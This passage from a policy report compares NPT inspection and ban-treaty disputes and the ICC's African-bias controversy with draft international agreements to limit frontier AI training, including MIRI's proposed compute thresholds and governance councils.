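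A second survey, of 3,200 American adults in January 2022, tested possible replies by the US government. In the election story, none made a clear difference, whether the government dismissed the charge, said it had acted to promote democracy or promised to do better. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees recovered 8 points of approval, while admitting the problem and describing steps to correct it recovered 11.

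## Nuclear backlash from the Additional Protocol dispute to the ban treaty

Jeffrey Knopf expected resentment of the nuclear-weapon states to lead less often to new weapons than to refusals to help strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Several developments since the 1990s can help test this prediction. Some NPT members have refused stricter inspections, a majority of the world's states have signed or joined a rival treaty banning nuclear weapons, and three NPT review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed document.

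### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors mostly check the nuclear material that a state has declared. This allowed Iraq to run its weapons programme before 1991 largely in undeclared buildings, some at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on nuclear fuel and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

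By 30 June 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, while 47 others with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The 144 include the five nuclear-weapon states and India, all of which have accepted narrower versions. The US version lets the United States exclude anything it considers important to its national security.

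With an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, whereas without one it can reach a conclusion only about the material the state has declared. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), an agency article reposted by Energy Jobline, reports that of the 137 states with both full safeguards and a protocol in 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 and was still looking into possible undeclared activities for 61.

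Accepting the protocol does not necessarily mean more visits. The IAEA has revised its method for planning inspections in states that have received the wider conclusion. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb, and put the most effort into routes that would take two years or less. By mid-2025 they had applied the method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. The agency has not yet assessed how to apply the method to the nuclear-weapon states.

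Many of the 47 states without a protocol are small countries with hardly any nuclear material. Their delay is probably due more to a shortage of officials than to protest, as Chayes and Chayes would predict. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, by contrast, have substantial nuclear expertise and have declined to adopt a protocol for decades.

### Resende and the condition of supply

Brazil built an enrichment plant at Resende using centrifuges developed by its navy. By early 2004, Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and was offering inspectors measurements of the uranium going in and out. The IAEA wanted to see more, since an operator could use hidden pipes to divert material. Brazilian officials said the panels protected commercial secrets, but some outside analysts suspected they hid the centrifuges' resemblance to a European design.

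The quarrel concerned Brazil's existing safeguards agreement, because Brazil had not signed the protocol, but it coincided with an American campaign to make the protocol universal. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that from the following year only states that had signed it be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. Under this proposal, a country that belonged to the NPT and had declared its plant could lose trade for declining a voluntary agreement.

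Inspectors visited Resende that October, and the two sides agreed the following month on smaller panels, which let inspectors see the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had already told Brazilians that the United States did not suspect them of wanting a bomb. Iran was treated much more harshly over enrichment at the time, but it had hidden its work for years, so the difference partly reflected Iran's conduct as well as Brazil's friendship with the United States.

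Bush's condition never became a general rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so Brazil, as a member, could block it. In 2011 the group adopted a narrower condition covering only technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The buyer must have a protocol in force or, until then, belong to a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. Among states without a protocol, only Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other through a joint agency, qualify. The suppliers plainly wrote this exception with those two countries in mind, but they at least expressed it as a principle, whereas they exempted India by name.

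Suppliers never agreed to make the Additional Protocol a condition of selling ordinary reactors. Russia is building four in Egypt, which has no such protocol. A group of chip-exporting states that wanted to require stricter AI inspections of buyers would face the same problem if one large exporter declined to join, and would have even more trouble with buyers that were themselves members.

### Protest, secrecy and rivalry

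Brazil's National Defence Strategy of 2008 made the refusal a matter of principle by ruling out new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarming. This is the response Knopf describes, and it came from a government that did not say it wanted a bomb. Brazil also had practical reasons to refuse. It still wanted to protect its centrifuge design, and it preferred not to reveal the fuel and suppliers for the nuclear-powered submarine its navy was working on.

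Egypt has said it will accept no further duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. It is objecting both to unequal treatment and to Israel's weapons, and the two complaints are hard to separate. Egypt may also have wanted less scrutiny of its own nuclear activities, since the IAEA found in 2004 and 2005 that it had failed to report some past experiments. Argentina has seemed less opposed to the Additional Protocol itself, but has been reluctant to sign without Brazil because the two share an inspection system.

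Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, which presses the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The other members, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, share this grievance but have the protocol in force. Anger at the nuclear-weapon states therefore does not by itself lead a government to refuse inspections. Neither does the wish to protect enrichment technology, since Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all have such technology and accepted the protocol, which allows them to shield commercial secrets. Brazil had both motives. Six critics and three enriching countries are a small sample, but they suggest that resentment matters most when a government already has another reason to refuse.

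The motives for refusing inspections also differ from the motives for wanting a bomb. Gallas (2026), in *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*, attributes Brazil's lack of nuclear weapons to the absence of an external threat and the expense of a programme. Neither factor would change much if the United States scrapped half its warheads.

Iran used the protocol as a bargaining tool. It applied the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal without ratifying it. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop on the 23rd, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News. Iran kept its ordinary safeguards agreement at the time, so it could retaliate without leaving the NPT. Members of an AI agreement that began with light inspections and planned to add stricter ones later could similarly withhold or suspend the additions and stay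 in good standing.

### A treaty with one rule for everyone

The ban treaty grew out of a 2010 statement in the NPT's own review process, in which the parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the harm a nuclear explosion would do to people and how little rescue services could help them. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two conferences. More than 150 governments took part in the third, but of the five, only the United States and Britain officially attended.

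In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. It chose rules that allowed majority decisions, so no nuclear state could veto the text as it could in a consensus forum. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

The treaty bans every member from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another state's. It has no counterpart to Article IX(3) of the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, a nuclear-armed state can join if it gives up its weapons under verification, and must then conclude a safeguards agreement. Members must also help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.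 The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 parties and signatories in November 2026, just over half of the world's 197 states. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. All 54 African governments support the treaty in some form, while 33 of Europe's 47 oppose it, mostly because they rely on American nuclear protection. Membership has grown more slowly than that of other treaties on weapons of mass destruction, though in recent years its growth has been roughly similar to that of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention at the same age.

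Support for the ban treaty matches refusal of the Additional Protocol only loosely. Brazil signed the treaty on the first day. Egypt voted for the text but did not sign it. Argentina also voted for the text, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor now lists Argentina, the United States and Canada as the treaty's only opponents in the Americas. If a shared sense of injustice drove both forms of resistance, one would expect the same governments to lead both.

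The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. A year later all five nuclear-weapon states argued that the treaty contradicted the NPT and might undermine it, and in 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified it to withdraw. The treaty's first review conference took place in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026, without the nuclear-armed states or countries under American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). Members adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed by consensus on nine decisions, including a mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances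 victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

States reached consensus on the nuclear ban treaty easily because those that disagreed were absent. Countries without frontier AI developers could likewise adopt, by majority vote, a ban on dangerous training runs with the same rules for every country, but it would not bind any of the leading companies.

### Whether the ban weakens the NPT

One of the two main criticisms of the ban treaty is that governments could use it to escape the NPT's inspections. The ban treaty requires a non-nuclear state to keep whatever safeguards it had when the treaty took effect, with ordinary safeguards as the minimum. Members that already had the Additional Protocol must therefore keep it, but the treaty does not require Brazil to accept it. Supporters can say that this removes no existing obligation, since the NPT does not require the protocol either. Critics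 can answer that a new treaty, drafted twenty years after the IAEA approved the model protocol, should have required more.

The other argument is that a rival forum gives dissatisfied states an alternative. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* in 2021 that non-nuclear states should leave the NPT and rely on the ban treaty. No member has done so. The ban treaty's preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone of disarmament and nonproliferation, and its members kept attending NPT conferences and asking the nuclear-weapon states to carry out Article VI.

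Most of the scholarship on this question compares legal texts and does not measure what governments did afterwards. The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force provides a rough check. It rose from about 130 when negotiators finished the ban treaty to 144 by mid-2025. The ban therefore did not stop the spread of stricter inspections, although nobody can say whether they would have spread faster without it. On the evidence so far, the treaty looks more like a supplement to the existing nuclear rules than a replacement for them. It has not achieved its main purpose either, since the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise or expand their arsenals.

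### Three review conferences without agreement

NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any member can block them. The disputes that ended the last three conferences were quite different from one another.

| Year | Immediate dispute | Who would not accept the text | Connection with double standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, with Britain and Canada | Arab states believed Israel was exempt |
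| 2022 | The Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied | Russia | A nuclear-weapon state blocked criticism of itself |
| 2026 | Iran's breaches and the attacks on Iran | Iran and the United States, with other disputes unsettled | Both sides accused the other of breaking the rules |

The 2015 failure goes back to the Middle East resolution that helped secure the treaty's permanent extension in 1995. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a regional conference in 2012, but it never met, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest. In 2015 Arab governments wanted the UN Secretary-General to call the conference by a fixed date, whether or not every state in the region had agreed on the agenda. Arms Control Today reports that the United States blocked consensus over this proposal. Israel so avoided a demand that the treaty's members had been making for twenty years.

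Of the three failures, this one best fits the complaint about friends of the powerful. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that in 2022, by contrast, Russia alone prevented agreement.

The 2026 conference broke down over the American sentence about Iran and the dropped passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The drafting shows that an attempt at compromise can produce its own double standard. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft also dealt with North Korea and the Ukrainian plant. Both references were dropped, apparently because Russia objected. The last version named Iran, which has no known bomb, but not North Korea, which left the treaty and built several. It kept only general language on attacks against nuclear facilities,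 without naming the states that had bombed Iran's.

On disarmament, Arms Control Today reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the role and number of their weapons. Drafters dropped a reminder that extending the treaty permanently did not mean the five could keep their arsenals permanently, which was what the non-nuclear states had feared most in 1995. The last draft also replaced a call for urgent negotiations with a recommendation for "constructive dialogue". However, other members defeated an American attempt to remove support for the nuclear test ban. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate from one another.

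Analysts disagree about how much of this to blame on Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that future ones should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues in effect that the dispute over Iran concealed the weaknesses of the draft as a whole. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the Iran sentence a very important reason for the impasse but said that other sections had also caused difficulties.

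Most states without nuclear weapons were ready to compromise, so these failures are hard to read as a revolt on their part. The New Agenda Coalition complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and the nuclear-weapon states had not. Nuclear-weapon states blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House points out that the members reached agreement in 1985 because Washington and Moscow both wanted it, even though Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor four years earlier and arsenals were near their peak. Relations between the great powers seem to explain the deadlocks better than the general level of resentment does.

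A failed conference also changes less than speakers suggest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members in 2026 that all their legal obligations remained. The 2005 conference also failed, yet governments kept accepting inspectors, and over the following decade the number of states with an Additional Protocol in force rose from about 70 to more than 120. Nakamitsu nevertheless warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states ignored Article VI.

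### Complaints about fairness and decisions to leave

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT and gone on to build a bomb. In 2003 it accused the IAEA of bias and of serving American policy, but its main stated reason for leaving was an American threat to its survival, and it had been secretly producing plutonium long before. The charge of double standards has therefore accompanied a withdrawal, but it has not been the evident cause of one. Brazil and Egypt have made the charge for decades and are still members.

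Iran might become a harder case. Sputnik Brasil's *Irã admite a retirada do tratado de não proliferação nuclear* (2026) reported on 1 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had suggested that Tehran could leave the treaty if attacks resumed. An Iranian government that left after another attack would certainly point to Israel's arsenal and to the bombing of inspected sites. But it would also have learned that membership had not protected it, and a government that had never thought about fairness could learn the same thing.

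## The International Criminal Court and the charge of African bias

The International Criminal Court (ICC) offers more evidence than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on whether complaints about fairness drive members away. Only North Korea has left that treaty, while nine ICC members have announced since 2016 that they would leave the court, and most of them accused it of bias or political motives. The court sits in The Hague and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It began work in 2002 under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and has about 125 member states, 33 of them African. Its critics say it prosecutes Africans and leaves the powerful alone.

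### How a case reaches the court

Any member state can refer a situation, the court's term for a set of events in a particular place, including one on its own territory. The UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country. The prosecutor can also start an investigation without a referral, but only if the judges agree. Within each situation, the prosecutor decides whom to charge. *The Gatekeeper of the ICC* (Bådagård and Klamberg, 2018) describes the legal criteria for choosing situations and cases as relatively open, which gives the prosecutor considerable discretion.

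The court can act only on crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's nationals, unless the UN Security Council refers a situation or a non-member accepts the court's jurisdiction. It must also leave a case to national courts if they are genuinely dealing with it.

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court, yet in the UN Security Council they can vote to refer other countries to it and veto any referral of themselves or their friends. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the other 13 Council members supported. The resolutions that referred Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011 also said that if a foreigner from a non-member state committed a crime there during a Council-authorised operation, only that person's own country could prosecute. In 2011 the court could try a Libyan pilot for bombing civilians in Libya, but it could not try an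 American pilot for doing so during the authorised operation.

The Council can also suspend the court's work on a matter for a year at a time. In 2002, under American pressure, it protected peacekeepers from non-member states for a year, and it later renewed that protection once. In 2013 African governments asked it to suspend the cases against Kenya's leaders, but the proposal got only seven of the nine votes it needed. The requests were not equivalent, since only the second would have interrupted cases already under way. Even so, African governments could say that the Council had refused them a protection it had given Americans.

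### Seventeen investigations

Between 2004 and 2022 the court opened these investigations:

| Route | In Africa | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Referral by the government concerned | Uganda (2004), Democratic Republic of Congo (2004), Central African Republic (2007 and 2014), Mali (2013) | Palestine (2021) |
| Referral by other members | None | Venezuela (2021), Ukraine (2022) |
| Referral by the Security Council | Darfur in Sudan (2005), Libya (2011) | None |
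| Prosecutor's own initiative | Kenya (2010), Côte d'Ivoire (2011), Burundi (2017) | Georgia (2016), Bangladesh and Myanmar (2019), Afghanistan (2020), Philippines (2021) |

The court's first nine investigations were all in Africa, and until June 2022 everyone it had publicly charged was African. But African governments had requested five of those investigations themselves, and the Security Council had requested two. Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the court's jurisdiction before the prosecutor acted, so only the Kenyan investigation began without an invitation from the government or the Security Council. African support had also helped to create the court. Of the first 60 states to ratify the Rome Statute, 27 were African (Dancy, Dutton and colleagues, 2019, *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?*). Of the eight investigations opened since 2016, only Burundi's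 is in Africa.

Referrals by governments can also bias whom the court prosecutes. A government that calls in the court usually expects it to pursue the government's enemies, and prosecutors need that government's help to reach witnesses and crime scenes. In Uganda, prosecutors charged leaders of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, and no government soldiers. Both people convicted over crimes in Mali had belonged to an Islamist armed group. The court's early record is probably better evidence of favouring cooperative governments over their opponents than of singling out Africa.

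### Gravity within the court's reach

Alette Smeulers, Maartje Weerdesteijn and Barbora Hola tested the charge of African bias in *The Selection of Situations by the ICC* (2015). They ranked countries by the severity of human rights violations from 2002 to 2011, using three databases on armed conflict, political terror and failing states. According to Tilburg University's summary, *International Criminal Court not biased against Africa* (2015), only three of the eight worst-affected countries had joined the court. The court was investigating two of them, Congo and Côte d'Ivoire, and was conducting a preliminary examination to decide whether to investigate the third, Afghanistan. Of the five non-members, the Security Council had referred only Sudan to the court.

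The court was investigating four of the ten worst-affected member states and conducting preliminary examinations in three. Smeulers and her colleagues conclude that the prosecutor generally focused on the gravest situations under the court's jurisdiction.

All four members under full investigation were African, however, while Afghanistan and Colombia remained at the preliminary stage. Consent explains much of this, because three of the four had referred themselves and the fourth, Côte d'Ivoire, had also consented. Colombia was also holding its own trials. Afghanistan is harder to explain. The court did not open a full investigation there until 2020, more than a decade after its preliminary examination began, and that year the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. In 2021 her successor, Karim Khan, set aside the allegations against American forces to concentrate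 on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. That decision is stronger evidence of deference to power than the number of African cases is.

An AI inspectorate could treat all its members impartially and still face the same accusation of bias. If the United States and China stayed out, it might find violations only in smaller countries.

### Al-Bashir and the Kenyan cases

African governments' support for the court weakened in March 2009, when its judges issued their first warrant for a sitting head of state, President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan. Al-Bashir called the ICC a "colonial court". That July the African Union told its members not to help arrest him, and he later visited several states that had a duty to arrest him, including Chad and Kenya. When he attended a summit in South Africa in June 2015, a South African court ordered the government to stop him from leaving, but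 officials let him fly home. ICC judges ruled in 2017 that South Africa had broken its obligations, but they did not refer it to the Security Council, which had not acted on earlier referrals of this kind.

The Kenyan cases concerned the violence that followed the December 2007 election. It killed about 1,100 people and displaced more than 600,000. A Kenyan commission recommended a special tribunal, but the government failed to create one. The ICC prosecutor then investigated and in December 2010 named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, politicians from opposing sides whose supporters had attacked each other.

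Kenyatta and Ruto formed an alliance, hired a British marketing firm and campaigned against the court as a foreign intrusion. In 2013 they won the presidency and deputy presidency. Dancy and colleagues cite polls in which close to 70 percent of Kenyans in mid-2010 wanted the suspects tried in The Hague, and 39 percent three years later said they supported the court. The questions differed, so the size of the fall is approximate. OpenGlobalRights' *Why an anti-ICC narrative may help Kenyan leaders win votes* argues that the campaign appealed to enough people to help produce Kenyatta's majorities. But in a 2013 exit poll of about 6,000 voters, only 3 percent called the court the most important issue.

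The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, and judges ended Ruto's case in April 2016. Prosecutors blamed the bribery and intimidation of witnesses. IWPR's *ICC Needs to Restore Credibility in Kenya* also blames flawed investigations for the damage to the court's reputation.

### Which Kenyans saw bias

In late 2015 Dancy and colleagues interviewed 507 people in parts of Kenya where the election violence had occurred. They asked whether the court was biased against Africa and whether it had no right to charge Kenyans.

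| Share agreeing | Kikuyu and Kalenjin | Other ethnic groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court is biased against Africa | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| The court has no right to charge Kenyans | 34% | 19% | 24% |

Belief that the court was biased was most common among people who shared an ethnic group with the accused, Kenyatta (a Kikuyu) and Ruto (a Kalenjin). Ignorance of the cases does not seem to explain this belief, because 463 of the 507 answered both factual questions about them correctly. More educated people were less likely to say they didn't know whether the court was biased, and more likely both to agree and to disagree that it was.

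Experience of the violence had the opposite effect. People who had witnessed or suffered violence had almost three times the odds of rejecting the charge of bias, rather than accepting it, as people who had not, after adjusting for ethnicity, education and other differences. Such experience lowered the estimated chance of agreeing that the court was biased by 30 percentage points among Kikuyu and Kalenjin and by 22.5 points among other groups. The survey was taken only once, so it cannot prove that the experience changed anyone's mind. Still, it suggests that leaders can spread a belief in bias most easily among people who have no personal reason to want a prosecution.

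People who saw the court as biased did not always reject its authority. About 55 percent of Kikuyu and Kalenjin respondents rejected the claim that it had no right to charge Kenyans. An outside court may also look fairer to people who distrust their own courts. *Support for the International Criminal Court in Africa* (Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke, 2015) reports that 66 percent of Kenyans thought their national judiciary treated people unequally.

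Dutton argues in *Bridging the Legitimacy Divide* that the court needed extensive face-to-face outreach to counter the leaders' campaign. Outreach would probably have helped people who had heard only the government's account. It would have done less for one survey respondent, who called the court biased because it was not prosecuting atrocities in Syria and Iraq. Better publicity would not have answered that complaint, which was about which countries the court could reach.

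### Nine announced withdrawals

In October 2016 Burundi, South Africa and Gambia announced that they would leave the court. Early in 2017, at Kenya's urging, the African Union adopted a non-binding strategy for mass withdrawal, though some members objected. A court spokesperson responded that the prosecutor was also examining Afghanistan, Colombia, Iraq, Palestine and Ukraine, according to IBTimes UK's *ICC 'not just about Africa'*. The mass withdrawal never happened.

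| State | Announced | The court's involvement at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 2016 | Preliminary examination | Left in 2017 |
| South Africa | 2016 | Dispute over al-Bashir's visit | Reversed in 2017 after a domestic court ruling |
| Gambia | 2016 | None known | Reversed in 2017 by a new president |
| Philippines | 2018 | Preliminary examination | Left in 2019 |
| Hungary | 2025 | Duty to arrest Israel's prime minister | Reversed in 2026 |
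| Mali | 2025 | Investigation | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso and Niger | 2025 | None known | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 2026 | Investigation | Not yet complete |

The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the court, calling it "a tool of neocolonial repression", as The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026) reports. They gave formal notice in June 2026. A Human Rights Watch commentary, republished as allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026), notes that their notices did not mention the atrocities their own forces are accused of. Mali had itself asked the court to investigate when the defendants were likely to be rebels. Venezuela, whose government is under investigation, called the court "geographically biased", according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi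 Büntetőbíróságból* (2026).

These governments had obvious reasons to want less scrutiny, so their complaints are weak evidence that bias caused them to leave. The reversals by Gambia and Hungary also suggest other motives, since both stayed after changes of government even though the court's record had hardly changed. Leaving also gives only partial protection. Judges approved the investigation of Burundi two days before its withdrawal took effect, and former members remain answerable for crimes committed while they belonged to the court.

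### Warrants for Putin, Netanyahu and Duterte

The court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. In November 2024 it issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, over the war in Gaza. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member, but the court claims jurisdiction because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine, which had accepted its authority, and in Palestine, which it treats as a member.

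President Joe Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the warrants for Israeli leaders outrageous. The United States has long argued that the court has no authority over citizens of non-member states, but that argument would rule out the case against Putin as well as the one against Netanyahu. A better American argument was that Israel has independent courts, which might have investigated the allegations themselves, but the ICC had seen no sign that they were prosecuting Netanyahu.

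Member states have also been inconsistent in enforcing the court's arrest warrants. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024 without arresting him. Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced its withdrawal from the court during the visit. It reversed that decision after Viktor Orbán lost power. Sereg (2026) writes in *Netanjahut és Putyint is letartóztathatják hazánkban, ha teljes jogú tagok maradunk* that both Putin and Netanyahu could now face arrest in Hungary.

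Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the country's former president, in March 2025 over killings in his campaign against drugs, and the government sent him to The Hague the same day. The Philippines had left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the charges concerned earlier events. Duterte had fallen out with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. before the arrest. The court can accuse leaders of powerful states, but it has no police force, so it usually gets defendants only when a government is willing to hand them over.

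### What the warrants gained and cost

South Africa's conduct is the best sign that wider prosecutions helped the court's standing. It tried to leave in 2016, but in November 2023 it joined four other members in asking the prosecutor to investigate events in Palestine. Some critics remained dissatisfied even after the prosecutor sought warrants for two Israeli leaders and three Hamas leaders. *Reading the ICC Prosecutor's statements on Palestine from the Global South* (Sayed, 2024) argues that he abandoned the court's practice of putting the gravest cases first by pursuing both sides. Wider prosecutions did not satisfy the governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger either. These governments, which have close ties with Russia, announced their withdrawal after the court pursued Putin and Netanyahu. No survey seems to have measured African opinion of the court before and after these warrants.

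In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on International Criminal Court officials, and the United States has since used it against more than a dozen people, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to dismantle the court and said he expected American allies to join the effort. The administration, too, accuses the court of bias, saying it has become politicised and treats Americans and Israelis unfairly.

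The United States allowed transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until about April 2027. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the United States made separate exceptions for information technology services, the staff pension plan and people in the court's custody. The court's need for these exceptions shows how much an international body can depend on American companies. An AI inspectorate that relied on American cloud services or banks would be vulnerable to the same pressure if it issued a finding against the United States.

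Many of the court's wealthy members have defended it. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands rejected the October sanctions in a joint statement but acknowledged that the measures could seriously hinder the court's work, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026). But France had suggested in November 2024 that Netanyahu might have immunity, because Israel was not a member of the court.

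The court has probably gained some credibility with governments that had accused it of sparing the West and its allies, but it has also provoked open hostility from the United States, which can disrupt its daily work. If the court dropped the Israeli cases to regain American tolerance, its critics would have better evidence of selective enforcement than the early African investigations gave them.

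## How AI limits have been proposed and applied so far

No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so there are no punishments for violations to compare. There are only proposals, which show who would hold power under an agreement, and restrictions that the United States has imposed unilaterally.

### A draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction if developers build superintelligent AI too soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted articles that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The main limits are the same for every member:

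| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility, within 120 days |

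The limit on chips reinforces the limits on training. An undeclared cluster just under the chip limit, about sixteen H100s (which together sold for about $500,000 in 2025), would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

The ban would restrict the leaders most, because only they train models far above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was already trained with about three times the permitted compute. The draft therefore has no equivalent of the NPT's Article IX(3), which exempts the states that already had the bomb. However, it does let developers keep running their existing models without giving other members access, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, which reduces the advantage of owning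 them.

The inequality lies mostly in who runs the agreement. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. Each member could veto decisions by the technical body that carries out the agreement, and amendments would bind all parties once the council's members agreed. A company planning a medium-sized training run in Brazil or California would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. This would put the United States and China on an equal footing with each other, but not with Brazil. The technical body would also share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments, while no other government would have a right to that information.

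Under the MIRI draft, any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. This reverses the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own data centres. A finding of noncompliance would also need consensus, so neither country could be found in breach without its own agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by placing declared data centres under continuous monitoring and leaving both governments free to use their own intelligence services.

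Any member with credible evidence that a state was moving towards superintelligence could punish it through what the draft calls protective actions, which the council would review only afterwards. Sanctions and similar measures would normally come first, followed by cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. Brazil would formally have the same right to strike a data centre in Texas as the United States would have to strike one in Brazil, but few states would be able to use that right. If the United States misused it, the United States could use its own vote to block the council from saying so.

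States that never joined would face the same actions, and members would also refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team defends this severity by arguing that a single reckless project anywhere could kill everyone, including people in states that had complied. The team also proposes rewards for joining, such as access to members' computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries.

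The essay cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with states that defy a ban. Iran is an awkward model for a treaty that needs wide support, because critics saw a double standard in the bombing of its inspected facilities.

Scher and colleagues recognise part of the problem. Their draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, most of which are probably in the leading states, and they warn that this could hurt the agreement if it is "viewed as unfair". They defend the council mainly on the realist grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China and that both will insist on a large say. Other powerful states could negotiate for seats.

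*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has nearly the same technical limits but a different constitution:

| | US–China version | Book version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority vote |
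| Medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Information about these runs | Goes to Washington and Beijing | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |

In the book version, eight of the 15 members could order an inspection of an American site over American objections. The difference between the two versions reflects a judgement about what the leading states would sign, so the technical case for a ban does not settle how equally to enforce it.

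### Proposals that ask for less

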